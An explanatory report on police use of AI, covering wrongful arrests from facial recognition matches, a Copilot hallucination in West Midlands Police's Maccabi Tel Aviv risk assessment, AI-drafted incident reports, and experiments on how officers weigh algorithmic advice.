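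In a case from Jacksonville Beach, Florida, police accused a man of trying to lure a child away from a McDonald's. When they arrested him, he told them he had been more than 300 miles away. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports that the key evidence police used against this alibi was the facial recognition match. Police should have used the alibi to test the match, because an alibi is one of the few things that can show a match to be wrong.

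Police later cleared him, and in June 2026 he joined a lawsuit by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) against the Jacksonville Beach police and others. The complaint alleges that police let the software "stand in for an investigation". CBS News calls him Richard Dillon and dates the arrest to 2023, while the ACLU of Georgia lists a Robert Dillion, arrested in August 2024 on a Jacksonville Beach warrant. The 2023 date may be that of the alleged offence.

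The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, a different agency, arrested another innocent man, a 38-year-old father. Payne (2026) calls him "Nick" in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*. The case cost him $45,000, and a court separated him from his daughter for a time. A judge ordered the authorities to expunge the case, but they failed to remove a police report, which could count against him if an officer or a risk model ever uses it.

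### Why a line-up doesn't confirm a face search

A line-up normally tests a suspect whom police found in some other way, such as through a fingerprint or a tip. If the suspect is innocent, there is no particular reason for him to look more like the offender than the other five people in the line-up do, so a witness who picks him provides new information. A face search removes this protection because it selects people who look like the offender. When police then ask a witness which of six people looks most like the offender, the witness can easily pick an innocent lookalike.

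The previous section's calculation for a reviewer's decision also applies to witnesses. In an example with invented figures, the chance before the line-up that the suspect is guilty is 25%, and a witness picks a guilty suspect 60% of the time.

| | Suspect found by other means | Suspect found by face search |
|---|---|---|
| Witness picks the suspect if guilty | 60% | 60% |
| Witness picks the suspect if innocent | 8% | 40% |
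| Chance of guilt after the witness picks the suspect | 71% | 33% |

In the first column, the witness's choice turns a weak lead into a fairly strong one, but in the second it barely strengthens the lead, and the suspect is still probably innocent. In both cases, the detective hears the same thing from the witness, and the judge reads the same account of it in the warrant application.

Filling the line-up with other close lookalikes would reduce the problem, since an innocent suspect would then stand out less. A witness may also have noticed something the camera missed, such as the offender's voice, height or limp, but a grid of six face photographs usually gives them no chance to use it. The contractor in Williams's case had no such extra information, because they knew only what was in the video.

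A detective who would hesitate to arrest someone based on software alone may feel much safer doing so once a witness has identified them. The line-up can therefore make an arrest more likely even when it adds little evidence that the suspect is the right person.

### How many wrongful arrests are there?

The broadest US review of how police act on matches is *Arrested by AI*, which Douglas MacMillan, David Ovalle and Aaron Schaffer published in the Washington Post in January 2025. They examined records from 23 police departments and found that 15 of them, in 12 states, had arrested people whom software had identified, though no independent evidence connected them to the crime. Most of these 15 departments had policies requiring corroboration. One police report described an uncorroborated result as a "100% match".

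The Post also examined the eight wrongful arrests known at the time and concluded that basic police work, such as checking alibis or comparing tattoos, would probably have ruled out most of the suspects. The ACLU of Georgia now lists more than a dozen people, including some arrested in Reno, Phoenix, New York and Orlando, and CBS News also wrote of "over a dozen" in June 2026. Tom's Hardware had called Lipps "at least the ninth" American in this position, but several arrests on the longer list predate hers, so the outlets probably knew of different cases.

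Williams's arrest can no longer be called an isolated mistake, which is how supporters of the technology described it when he sued in 2021, according to the ACLU of Georgia. But neither the list nor the Post's review gives a rate of wrongful arrests. The Post counted departments, so a department that made one uncorroborated arrest counts the same as one that made a hundred. An uncorroborated arrest can also be of the right person. The list can't be used to calculate a rate because nobody knows how many searches US police run.

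The Metropolitan Police ran 7,745 retrospective searches in the first half of 2025 and sent 3,147 matches to investigators, or about 41%. For sexual offences the share was lower, at 131 matches from 410 searches. These figures count leads, and don't show how many named the right person or ended in an arrest. They are therefore compatible with very different numbers of arrests of innocent people. London would have about 60 such arrests a year if one lead in a hundred led to one, and fewer than one a year if one lead in ten thousand did.

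The known cases are also an unusual sample. Lipps had bank records from the right days, and Dillon had been hundreds of miles away. Someone who lives near the scene of the crime, pays in cash and spent the evening at home alone would find it much harder to prove that the software was wrong. He might plead guilty to a lesser charge, or the prosecutor might quietly drop the case, and neither outcome would put him on the list of known cases. Some defendants never learn that police used a face search at all. The true number must be higher than the list shows, though no one can say by how much.

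### What inspectors found in England and Wales

In November 2025 the home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, asked HMICFRS, the police inspectorate, to examine how UK forces use the results of retrospective searches. The inspectorate visited seven forces and the National Crime Agency in March and April 2026 and published *How police forces and the National Crime Agency use retrospective facial recognition* in November 2026.

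Police in the UK are supposed to treat a match as intelligence, which can guide an investigation but can't prove who committed the crime. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* reports that the inspectors found some investigators "didn't know that RFR [retrospective facial recognition] results were intelligence rather than evidence". Others didn't make enough enquiries to corroborate a match before acting on it. In a few cases, officers relied so heavily on the results that they took what the inspectors called "inappropriate investigative action".

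The inspectors' phrases "some investigators" and "a small number of cases" are the only indication of how often officers acted wrongly. A Home Office survey published at the same time gives a better idea of how many misunderstand the rules. A match does not meet the legal requirement for evidence of identification, but Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* reports that about a third of respondents got this wrong or were unsure. Nearly two-thirds could not recall any facial recognition training in the past year.

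The 779 respondents were users of the Police National Database, 13% of those eligible. Investigators who only receive the results may know less than these users. But an officer who gets the legal question wrong may still check an alibi out of habit, so a third of officers misunderstanding the rule doesn't mean that a third of matches go unchecked.

Experienced investigators generally understood that they needed to corroborate a match. Less experienced investigators often didn't, and they were also more likely to request searches, so a lookalike's name was more likely to reach someone less prepared to question it.

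Forces are meant to catch such problems by auditing at least 1% of their search records. Most could not show that they had done so, according to National Police Chiefs' Council figures reported by LBC.

| State of the audit | Forces |
|---|---|
| Examined more than the required 1% | 10 |
| Examined the correct number | 2 |
| Auditor had no access to the database | 2 |
| No auditor appointed | 7 |
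| No return, or an incomplete one | 22 |

Where audits took place, they found mistakes made before any match appeared. Some users had uploaded blurred images or images with several faces, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage. The inspectors also found that the searchable database still held custody photographs that forces should have deleted under the police's own rules, so the people in them can turn up as someone's lookalike.

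HMICFRS couldn't establish with certainty whether the software's bias, which the National Physical Laboratory had measured, contributed to any wrongful arrests. This offers little reassurance, because forces often lacked the records to trace what a search had led to. The forces also couldn't clearly show that the searches improved their performance.

HMICFRS says that face searches have reduced the need to publish suspects' pictures in media appeals, which can also expose innocent people to suspicion. The inspectors praised FaceReveal, software that West Yorkshire Police uses to manage and analyse its face-search cases. They also recommended that police chiefs decide by the end of 2027 what information forces must record about searches and their outcomes. If forces recorded how many leads turned out to be wrong, and at what stage someone noticed, it would become possible to calculate an error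 rate.

Police chiefs largely accepted the criticism. Amanda Blakeman, who leads on the Police National Database for the National Police Chiefs' Council, said that work on the recommended areas had already begun and that a match provides "investigative leads, not evidence". Williams was arrested despite a printed warning to the same effect. The campaign group Big Brother Watch says that wrongful arrests have already happened in the UK. It cites Alvi Choudhury, whom police held for nine hours, and a roofer from Harlesden, in London, whose case reached court.

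### A misread number plate

Police have acted on wrong matches that almost anyone could have spotted, not only on difficult face comparisons. In April 2024 an automated reader misread a digit on Brandon Upchurch's number plate in Toledo, Ohio, and matched it to a stolen vehicle. Officers stopped his pickup truck at gunpoint, and a police dog bit him.

The match was far easier to check here than in any of the face-search cases. An officer following the truck could have compared its plate with the number in the alert, which takes a few seconds and no training. Flock, the company whose camera read the plate, tells police to confirm an alert by eye before acting on it. But the officer who has to do this may be driving and expects a car thief.

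Officers would not catch every error of this kind by reading the plate themselves. If the owner has recovered a stolen car but police haven't updated the list, a correct reading can still send officers after an innocent driver. To catch that error, they would have to ask a dispatcher whether the theft report is still open, preferably before drawing their guns.

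## What happens when a chatbot gives police a false answer?

A chatbot's false answer reaches police as a finished sentence, which an officer can paste straight into a report. It comes with nothing to compare it against, such as a number plate or a pair of photographs, so someone has to look for evidence elsewhere to find the mistake. They have little reason to look when the sentence reads well. In England, a football match that never took place got into an official risk assessment this way. Many press accounts blame this error for a ban on visiting fans, although the advice to exclude them had come eight days earlier.

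### How a chatbot produces a false statement

A language model, the program behind a chatbot, writes a reply one word or part of a word at a time. At each step it calculates how likely each possible next piece is, given the text so far, and adds one of the likelier ones. Its training text includes thousands of sentences about which club played which, where and when. If someone asks when a club last played in England, the model can answer with a plausible opponent, competition and date, whether or not the match happened. A false statement produced this way is called a hallucination.

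In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai of OpenAI and colleagues attribute false answers partly to rare facts. A model can learn grammar from millions of sentences, but the date of an obscure event may appear in the training text once or never, and the model can't work it out from a rule. They calculate that if a fifth of birthdays appear only once in the training text, a model that has had only its initial training should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

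They also blame the tests that developers use. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a guess has a chance *p* of being right, it earns *p* points on average, while admitting ignorance earns nothing, so developers who train for high scores end up rewarding guesses. If a wrong answer cost *c* points, a guess would earn:

*p* − (1 − *p*)*c*

This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *c* ÷ (1 + *c*). With a penalty of three points, a model would score best by answering only when it had more than a 75% chance of being right.

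Many chatbots now search the web or a set of files before answering. The software copies passages from the documents it finds into the model's input, and the model uses them to write its reply. This helps a lot if a passage contains the answer. But the search may find a page about a different match, or the model may merge details from two pages. If no page contains the answer, the model may make one up, as it might without a search.

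In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Varun Magesh and colleagues tested commercial legal research tools that retrieve documents to help answer questions. The tools gave false or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of the questions, fewer than a general chatbot without retrieval. In a 2025 study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists checked answers to questions about the news from Microsoft's Copilot and three other chatbots. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and major inaccuracies in 20%. Neither study used police questions, and newer models may well do better.

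Unlike a face search, a chatbot normally shows no score with its answer. The model calculates probabilities for the wording of the reply, not for whether it is true. It might give "on 9 November" and "on the ninth of November" a probability of 40% each because they are two ways to write the same date. A false claim that many websites repeat could have a very high probability.

Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that software can detect some of this unstated uncertainty by asking a model the same question several times and checking whether the answers agree in meaning. If the opponent changes from one answer to the next, the model is probably guessing. The method can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time. An officer could repeat a question in a minute or two, but probably wouldn't think to do so after a confident reply.

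### The match that never took place

Aston Villa, a Birmingham football club, played the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv on 6 November 2025. Before the match, Birmingham City Council's safety advisory group, which includes the council, police and others, had to advise on whether Maccabi fans could attend. West Midlands Police assessed the risk for the group.

Sir Andy Cooke, then chief inspector of constabulary, examined what the police had told the group. His team conducted 20 interviews, obtained about 200 documents and watched recordings of the meetings. He set out his preliminary views in a letter to the home secretary of 14 January, *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026).

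In a report for the group's meeting on 24 October, the police wrote that Maccabi's most recent match in the UK was against West Ham on 9 November 2023, in the Europa Conference League. That match never happened. West Ham played at home that evening against the Greek club Olympiacos, in the Europa League. The false claim was plausible because it included a real club and the date of a real match, but anyone could have corrected it in a few minutes by looking up West Ham's results.

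Craig Guildford, the chief constable, told Cooke that the force had not used AI to prepare the report. Another interviewee from the force said the match came from a Copilot search and described it as "an AI hallucination". Neither Cooke's letter nor the later parliamentary report reproduces the question or Copilot's full reply, so it is unclear whether Copilot found a web page and garbled it or produced the match without a source.

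Guildford had also given Parliament two wrong explanations, according to the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026). On 1 December he blamed "social media scraping", and on 6 January he said that the information came from a Google search and that the force did not use AI. He corrected this in a letter on 12 January, 80 days after the meeting for which the police wrote the report. The committee saw evidence that Copilot had been used without authorisation and that nobody had initially told him about it. A chatbot's answer pasted into a report looks like any other sentence, so a senior officer who doesn't ask about its source can't know that it came from a chatbot.

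### Did the false match cause the ban?

Henry Moore reported for LBC that a report based on information from Copilot led to the ban. Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* similarly described the false match as helping to justify the ban. Cooke and the committee reconstructed the order of events from letters and recordings, and that order doesn't fit the claim that the match caused the ban.

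| October 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1st | A West Midlands officer speaks to Dutch police by video about disorder around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024 |
| 7th | Police brief the advisory group orally |
| 8th | The gold commander, who is in overall charge of the operation, recommends that the group review whether away fans should attend |
| 9th | The group's chair asks for a clearer rationale for excluding them |
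| 10th | The gold commander replies with a letter that includes false claims about Amsterdam |
| 16th | Police give another oral briefing, and the group confirms its advice to give away fans no tickets |
| 24th | The group meets again and receives the written report, which includes the false match |

Cooke was satisfied that the main briefing on 7 October was not materially inaccurate. The briefing on 16 October didn't contain the errors from the letter or the further ones in the written report. Neither Cooke nor the committee says that the letter mentioned the West Ham match. The group therefore appears to have given its advice before anyone told it about the match.

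AI may still have influenced the advice. The committee found that some information in the 10 October letter came from an AI search. It didn't identify which parts, but the letter claimed that "people were thrown into the river" and that the disorder targeted Muslim communities. The group's chair had asked for stronger reasons because others had challenged the proposal, so the letter may have helped to persuade them.

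The police already preferred to exclude the fans when the chair wrote on 9 October. According to the committee, the "tipping point" for the force was its assessment of events in Amsterdam. The committee doesn't say when staff questioned Copilot, so the answers may have helped form that assessment or only supplied arguments for it afterwards.

The false match could also have helped keep the ban in place. After public criticism of the advice, the chair described the meeting on 24 October as "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue". The police conduct watchdog has since said the written report "underpinned" the decision, which makes sense only if the decision includes this second meeting. But Maccabi had already announced on 20 October that it would decline any tickets, so a change of advice might have made little difference. One match two years earlier also seems unlikely to have mattered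 as much as the claims about violence in Amsterdam.

There was also a real risk of disorder. In early September, police had high-confidence intelligence of local tension and of calls for people in Birmingham to "arm themselves" before the match. The committee found that the force played down this threat and emphasised the danger from the visiting fans. Even a written report with no AI errors could have misled the group about who was in danger.

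### Where did the other errors come from?

Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in the written report, and made clear that these were only some of them.

| Claim in the police report | What Cooke found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi played West Ham in November 2023 | The match never took place, and an interviewee attributed the claim to Copilot |
| The Netherlands deployed 5,000 officers | Dutch police said they deployed 1,200, while West Midlands records of their briefing say about 2,000 |
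| More than 200 fans had links to the Israeli army | The police combined several sources and wrongly stated the result as fact |
| 500–600 fans targeted Muslim communities | Fans targeted individuals, not residential communities |
| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | Dutch police told Cooke about one flag, and official reports recorded three incidents involving flags |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | An official report mentioned one alleged assault on one driver |
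| They threw members of the public into the river | Someone, apparently from a pro-Palestinian group, threw a Maccabi fan into a canal |
| Several Dutch officers suffered injuries | One officer suffered hearing loss |

Cooke attributed only the West Ham match to AI, but the committee saw confidential evidence that some of the key claims about Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query. The number of AI errors is therefore probably higher than one, but neither source gives a total.

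At least one of the errors has a plausible human explanation. Dutch police told Cooke's inspectors that they had mentioned 5,000 officers to the force, but in connection with an Israeli national team match in Paris. Guildford told the committee that the figure for Amsterdam was a "professional assumption". A person can merge two events into a false one, as a language model can, and a reader can't tell from the resulting sentence which of them made the error.

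Nearly all the claims about Amsterdam exaggerate the violence or the fans' part in it. Carelessness alone would probably have produced understatements as well as exaggerations. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias about the fans had influenced the force's assessment, and the committee agreed. An officer who already expected trouble from the fans would have had little reason to question an answer that described it. Cooke and the committee found no evidence that antisemitism motivated the recommendation.

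The force also skipped some of its usual checks. Some of the information in the report had not gone through its dedicated intelligence structure, and the commander responsible for intelligence took no part in preparing the report. As a result, the people whose job was to ask where each claim came from did not check all of it. The officer who spoke to the Dutch police had written up his handwritten notes in an email and then disposed of the notes, so nobody could check the claims against them.

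Several people still had a chance to catch the errors. The silver commander, in charge of tactics, prepared the report, and the most senior level of the force apparently approved it. The advisory group then accepted what the police told it, although the committee pointed out that the events in Amsterdam were a matter of public record. The Sunday Times raised doubts a month later after going to the source of the claims, the Dutch police. Rereading the report would not have revealed the errors.

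### Investigations since the letter

The inspectorate's final report kept the account of the Copilot error, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026). The report recommended quality checks on intelligence products and risk assessments made with AI. West Midlands Police says it has barred AI from similar intelligence work.

The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC) is investigating five people, including Guildford, who has retired. In August 2026 the IOPC said there was an indication that he, a senior officer and a member of staff may have committed gross misconduct. It alleges that the staff member obtained inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. It is also investigating whether Guildford and the senior officer failed to ensure that the report was accurate. The IOPC has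 not yet decided whether anyone has a case to answer.

### Police reports drafted from body-camera audio

Police in the United States also use language models to write reports about incidents they attended. The best-known product is Draft One, launched in 2024 by Axon, which makes body cameras and Tasers. Software transcribes the audio from an officer's body camera, and a language model turns the transcript into a narrative within seconds. The draft has bracketed gaps where the officer must add details. The officer then edits the draft and confirms that it is accurate before submitting it.

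Axon told the Associated Press in 2024 that it had turned down the model's "creativity", which makes the model stick more closely to the most likely wording. This should reduce invented details, but that wording can still be wrong. Transcription can also introduce errors. Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition program, in *Careless Whisper* (2024) and found that about 1% of transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken. Axon's transcription may perform differently, and a street arrest is usually noisier than the recordings in that study.

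The officer has to check that the draft attributes each remark to the right speaker, doesn't present jokes as serious statements, and leaves out voices from a television or radio. Draft One uses only the audio, so the officer must also add anything that people saw but didn't mention, such as a knife on a table. This is easier in one respect than checking a claim about a football match in another country, because the officer was there and has a recording. But replaying the whole recording could take longer than writing the report, and an officer who relies on memory may remember the incident differently after reading the draft.

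Matt Gilmore, a police sergeant in Oklahoma City, gave the Associated Press an example of this difficulty in 2024. He called a draft report completely accurate and said it even included a detail he didn't remember hearing, a car's colour, which another officer had mentioned. The detail may well have been right, but a court would normally take the report as Gilmore's account of the incident, and he could not have vouched for the colour from memory.

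Some documented errors are easy to spot. Police in Heber City, Utah, were testing report-writing software when it produced a draft in which an officer turned into a frog, because the Disney film *The Princess and the Frog* was playing in the background. Less absurd errors are more likely to go unnoticed. In 2024, prosecutors in King County, Washington, announced that they would not accept reports written with AI. They described one that was excellent except that it mentioned an officer who had not been at the scene.

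General chatbots carry a greater risk because they may have no transcript to work from, and a model given little information has to supply most of the account itself. In November 2025 Sara Ellis, a federal judge in Chicago, noted that an immigration agent had asked ChatGPT to write a report from a short description of an encounter and some pictures. She wrote that this practice might explain why agents' use-of-force reports didn't match their body-camera footage.

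### Do AI drafts save time, and are they accurate?

Axon promoted Draft One as a way to cut paperwork, but the most rigorous published trial found no significant difference in how long officers took to write reports with and without AI assistance. The randomised trial, described by Ian Adams and colleagues in *No Man's Hand* (2024), covered 755 reports by 85 officers at a medium-sized US police department. A wider comparison of about 6,000 reports over a year gave the same result.

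Police in Anchorage, Alaska, also decided against Draft One after a trial in which it didn't save the time they had hoped for, partly because officers had to review the drafts. A sergeant in Heber City, by contrast, estimated that report-writing software saved him six to eight hours a week. He may be right about his own work, but the trial is much stronger evidence about officers in general. The trial did test an early version, though, and later ones may be faster to use.

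There is less evidence on accuracy. Axon has published a blind comparison in which reviewers rated its drafts at least as highly as officers' own reports for qualities such as completeness and neutrality. Reviewers can judge these qualities from the text, but someone has to compare a report with the recording to find out whether it is true, including whether it names the right speaker.

The harm also depends on how many errors officers catch. Suppose a police department files 50,000 reports a year from AI drafts, 5% of the drafts contain a serious error, and officers correct 80% of these. Officers would correct 2,000 of the 2,500 flawed drafts and file the other 500 with errors. If they corrected only half, they would file 1,250 with errors. These figures are invented because no published study provides the real ones for Draft One.

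The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, reported in 2025 that Axon had deliberately designed its report-writing software, Draft One, not to keep the original draft after an officer edited it. Without that draft, a defence lawyer who finds a mistake in a report can't tell whether the software or the officer made it, and an evaluator can't tell how many mistakes officers corrected. California now requires agencies to keep the first draft, which should make it possible to study those corrections there.

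### How well do language models handle police files?

Very few published studies test language models on police intelligence or case files, and most of them measure how well the model does alone. Sam Relins, Daniel Birks and Charlie Lloyd (2025) compared several models with human coders in *Using Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability in Police Incident Narratives*. The task was to read short accounts of encounters between Boston police and the public and mark signs of mental ill health, drug misuse, alcohol dependence or homelessness.

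The models were very good at picking out accounts with no sign of vulnerability, which could save people a lot of reading. They disagreed with the human coders more often about the rest. Changing the race or sex of the person in an account had very little effect on the results. The study compared labels on existing text, so it doesn't show whether a police officer would notice when a model had missed someone who needed help.

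The closest evidence on summarising case files comes from immigration work. In *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), the Home Office reported on its test of a tool that summarises asylum interviews. The tool saved an average of 23 minutes per case, but 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the interview transcript, and the Home Office removed them from the pilot. Removing them protected applicants during the test, but it meant the trial couldn't show how often caseworkers would have caught those errors themselves.

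Police may already be using chatbots for more serious decisions than these studies cover. The IOPC is investigating a Derbyshire detective who allegedly used AI to make policy decisions, assess risk and justify decisions in criminal investigations. Derbyshire Constabulary had authorised Copilot in May 2025 for drafting reports and summarising information, on condition that officers didn't enter operational, sensitive or personal data, which the detective allegedly did.

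In October 2026 the IOPC warned police chiefs that officers could commit misconduct without realising it if their force's AI policy was unclear. At the time, it was running two investigations into alleged gross misconduct involving AI and knew of other cases that forces had handled themselves. These cases don't show how often chatbots mislead police, because they include only uses of the software that someone noticed.

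## Do officers defer to tools, ignore them or use them to confirm their own views?

Officers do all three, depending partly on what they already believe and partly on how the tool affects their work. In an experiment with Dutch police, officers trusted a system's advice more when it matched their own judgement. In a US survey, people with police or legal experience gave an algorithm's advice slightly more weight than a judge's. Researchers who observed a police department found staff quietly resisting prediction software. None of this research measured whether people made better decisions with the tool, so it doesn't establish whether they should have followed the advice.

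### An experiment with Dutch police

In *‘Just like I thought’* (2023), Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen gave 124 Dutch police officers up to three short online scenarios in which offenders had just fled a burglary, a cash machine robbery or a stabbing. A map showed two places where the officer could go to intercept them. A mock AI system, modelled on one that the Dutch police were developing, predicted the escape routes and recommended one of the two places. The officer chose a place and rated their trust in the recommendation from 1 to 7.

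The researchers had interviewed officers beforehand to find out which place most would consider right. In the robbery, for example, the offenders left in a fast car, and officers said that such offenders almost always head for a motorway. Recommending that officers wait near the motorway therefore agreed with professional judgement, while recommending the other place went against it. The researchers randomised which place the system recommended and whether it gave a reason.

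The officers completed 294 scenarios with advice.

| Advice | Scenarios | Average trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Against professional judgement, no reason given | 72 | 4.73 |
| Against professional judgement, reason given | 90 | 4.98 |
| In line with professional judgement, no reason given | 56 | 5.26 |
| In line with professional judgement, reason given | 76 | 5.25 |

Officers' trust was 0.38 points lower when the advice went against professional judgement (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.62). This is a modest difference of about a third of a standard deviation. The officers still rated the contrary advice well above the midpoint of 4, so they did not reject it outright.

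Part of the difference may come from how much the officers trusted technology in general. Among officers who received advice without a reason, those who received agreeing advice scored 5.60 out of 7 on this measure, and those who received contrary advice scored 5.03. Selten and colleagues considered this difference too small to matter much and suggested that the advice itself might have caused it. But it is about as large as the gap in trust between the same two groups. The two groups that received a reason had nearly equal general trust in technology, and the gap in trust between them was only 0.27 points.

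Officers who trusted the advice more were also more likely to follow it. If *T* is an officer's trust rating, the published results give the chance of following the advice as:

1 ÷ (1 + e^(0.905 − 0.243*T*))

At a trust rating of 4.73, the chance that an officer follows the advice is about 56%, and at 5.26 it is about 59%. The difference in trust therefore accounts for very little difference in behaviour. Overall, the published statistics imply that officers followed the advice about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

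The scenarios had no right answer because the offenders weren't real, so the experiment can't show whether an officer who rejected the system's advice avoided a mistake or made one.

### What would the officers have done without advice?

An officer who goes to the motorway after the system recommends it may have planned to go there anyway. To find out whether advice changes decisions, researchers need to know what similar officers choose without it. The experiment included a group that received no advice, but the 2023 article left it out because the researchers didn't need it to test their hypotheses. *Can Explainable AI Mitigate Decision-Making Errors Induced by Algorithms* (Selten, 2021), a master's thesis on the same experiment, reports the group's results.

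These officers saw both places on the map but received no recommendation. In the robbery and the stabbing, they clearly preferred the place the researchers had expected. In the burglary, they split evenly, so they had no shared professional judgement that the advice could match or contradict.

Across the three scenarios combined, advice that agreed with the expected choice made officers significantly more likely to choose it, while contrary advice had no significant effect. Selten concluded that officers were more prone to confirmation bias than to automation bias. The agreeing advice still changed some decisions, presumably by officers who were wavering.

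But the stabbing scenario had the opposite result. Only 8% of officers without advice chose the less popular place, and significantly more chose it when the system recommended it without giving a reason. Selten describes the increase as 84%, which is hard to interpret. A relative increase of 84%, from 8% to about 15%, would not be statistically significant in groups of about 24 officers, so the actual shift was probably larger. Selten acknowledges that the shift is a sign of automation bias.

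One explanation is that the officers were unsure of their own views, even when nearly all of them agreed. Those who chose a location in the stabbing scenario without advice rated their certainty at 52 out of 100 on average. They had a short text and a simple map, whereas an officer on a real call might know the roads and have heard the suspect's description over the radio. The experiment may show how officers treat advice that contradicts a hunch, and they could be much less willing to change their minds about something they feel sure of.

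The researchers also classified advice by what officers in general would think, without first asking each participant for their own choice. Some officers who received "contrary" advice must therefore have agreed with it, which probably made the difference in trust look smaller than it was.

### Is it a bias to trust advice that agrees with you?

An officer can reasonably trust a tool's advice more when it matches their own judgement. Suppose an officer choosing between two places is right 70% of the time when working alone, a tool is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Both will be right in 56% of cases (0.7 × 0.8) and both wrong in 6% (0.3 × 0.2). They will therefore agree in 62% of cases, and when they agree, the tool will be right about 90% of the time (56 ÷ 62).

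The tool alone is right in 24% of cases and the officer alone in 14%. When they disagree, one of them must be right, so the tool is right in 24 out of every 38 disagreements, or about 63%. The table repeats the calculation for officers with different levels of skill.

| Officer right when working alone | Tool right when they agree | Tool right when they disagree | Better choice when they disagree |
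|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 31% | The officer's |
| 70% | 90% | 63% | The tool's |
| 50% | 80% | 80% | The tool's |

An officer with any useful knowledge of their own should trust the tool more when it agrees with them. Both confirmation bias and sensible weighing of the evidence would therefore produce the result that Selten and colleagues found. To distinguish the two, we would need to know what officers do when they disagree with the tool, and whether the officer or the tool is usually right. Always sticking to their own choice is correct for officers in the first row, but leads those in the second row to make more mistakes than necessary.

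Selective trust is harder to defend when the prior belief is a stereotype. In work cited by Selten and colleagues, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc asked people to make decisions about teachers. Participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance, from either an algorithm or a human expert, that contradicted other evidence. They were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert. In a second experiment, participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. The source of the prediction again made no significant difference.

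Alon-Barkat and Busuioc then repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants and did not find this selective use of advice. They ran this experiment shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, and they suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. The first two experiments used members of the public, so the different result may also reflect the civil servants' training or how they thought they ought to answer.

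For police, this kind of selective use would be dangerous because software can learn the same stereotypes from past police records. If an officer and a tool share a mistaken belief about a neighbourhood, the officer would feel more confident when they agree, even though their agreement adds no evidence because their mistakes are not independent.

### Do explanations make a difference?

Developers often propose explanations as a remedy for both blind trust and unjustified distrust. In the Dutch experiment, adding a reason to the advice had no statistically significant effect on trust. The estimated increase was 0.13 points (confidence interval -0.13 to 0.40), so a large effect is unlikely but a small one remains possible. The thesis also found that explanations had no significant effect on where officers chose to go.

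Each reason was a single, fairly general sentence. In the burglary, the offenders fled on a scooter with a German number plate. The reason given for one place was that it lay on the quickest route to Germany, and for the other that burglars often flee along quiet roads. Both reasons are plausible, but an officer who already knows these facts learns nothing from them. The reasons also don't show how often the system is right.

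An explanation is most useful when it lets the officer discover a specific mistake. If the system recommends the quickest route to Germany and the officer knows a bridge on it is closed, the explanation gives the officer good grounds for rejecting the advice. None of the explanations in the experiment exposed such an error, and Selten recommends that later research test ones that do.

Average trust is also a poor measure of whether explanations work, because a good explanation should increase trust in correct advice and reduce it in wrong advice. If a tool were right in half of cases, and explanations raised trust by one point in those cases and lowered it by one point in the rest, average trust wouldn't change, even though officers would be making better use of the tool.

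Earlier experiments with members of the public gave mixed results on the effects of explanations. According to Selten and colleagues, Marco Ribeiro and others found in 2016 that explanations helped people spot an algorithm's mistakes, while Jasper van der Waa and others found in 2021 that explanations could persuade people to follow incorrect advice. A police force therefore shouldn't assume that adding explanations is harmless.

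Information about a tool's error rate, which nobody in the Dutch experiment received, might help more than a reason for each recommendation. For *Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support*, Veale, Van Kleek and Binns (2018) spoke to a police modeller who was developing forecasts of car accidents. Because accidents are rare, the system appeared to be almost 100% accurate. This impressed senior managers, but its precision was only 20%. The modeller found that people understood the forecast only when told that there was a one in five chance of an accident at a certain place the next day.

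### How much weight do police and lawyers give an algorithm?

Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues (2025), in *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals’ Trust in Algorithms*, compared advice from an algorithm with advice from people. In October and November 2022, they surveyed 1,019 Americans with experience in law enforcement or legal work. About 300 had worked in law enforcement, and the others included lawyers, law students, paralegals and a few judges.

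In the first of three experiments, respondents read short profiles of eight real defendants from Florida and estimated the chance that each would commit another felony within two years. They then saw a second estimate and could change their own. A random draw determined whether the second estimate was attributed to an algorithm, an experienced judge or a survey of 286 people like the respondents, but the number was the same whatever the stated source.

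Kennedy and colleagues measured the influence of the advice by how far respondents moved towards it:

weight of advice = change in the respondent's estimate ÷ distance between the first estimate and the advice

Someone who starts at 30%, receives advice of 70% and revises to 40% has moved 10 of the possible 40 points, so the weight given to the advice is 0.25. A weight of 0 means the respondent ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely.

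About 79% of respondents relied mainly on their own judgment, giving the advice less than half the weight, compared with 72% in an earlier survey of the general public with a similar design. Of the three sources of advice, they gave the most weight to the algorithm, about 6% more than to the judge, who received about 12% more than the survey of peers. On a simpler measure, the distance between the final estimate and the advice, the difference between the algorithm and the judge was not statistically significant. The safest conclusion is that respondents trusted the algorithm at least as much as the judge.

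The second experiment concerned face recognition. Respondents imagined that they were judges deciding whether to issue a warrant to search a robbery suspect's home. The identification came from one of three sources:

- an anonymous informant who had seen the surveillance footage on television
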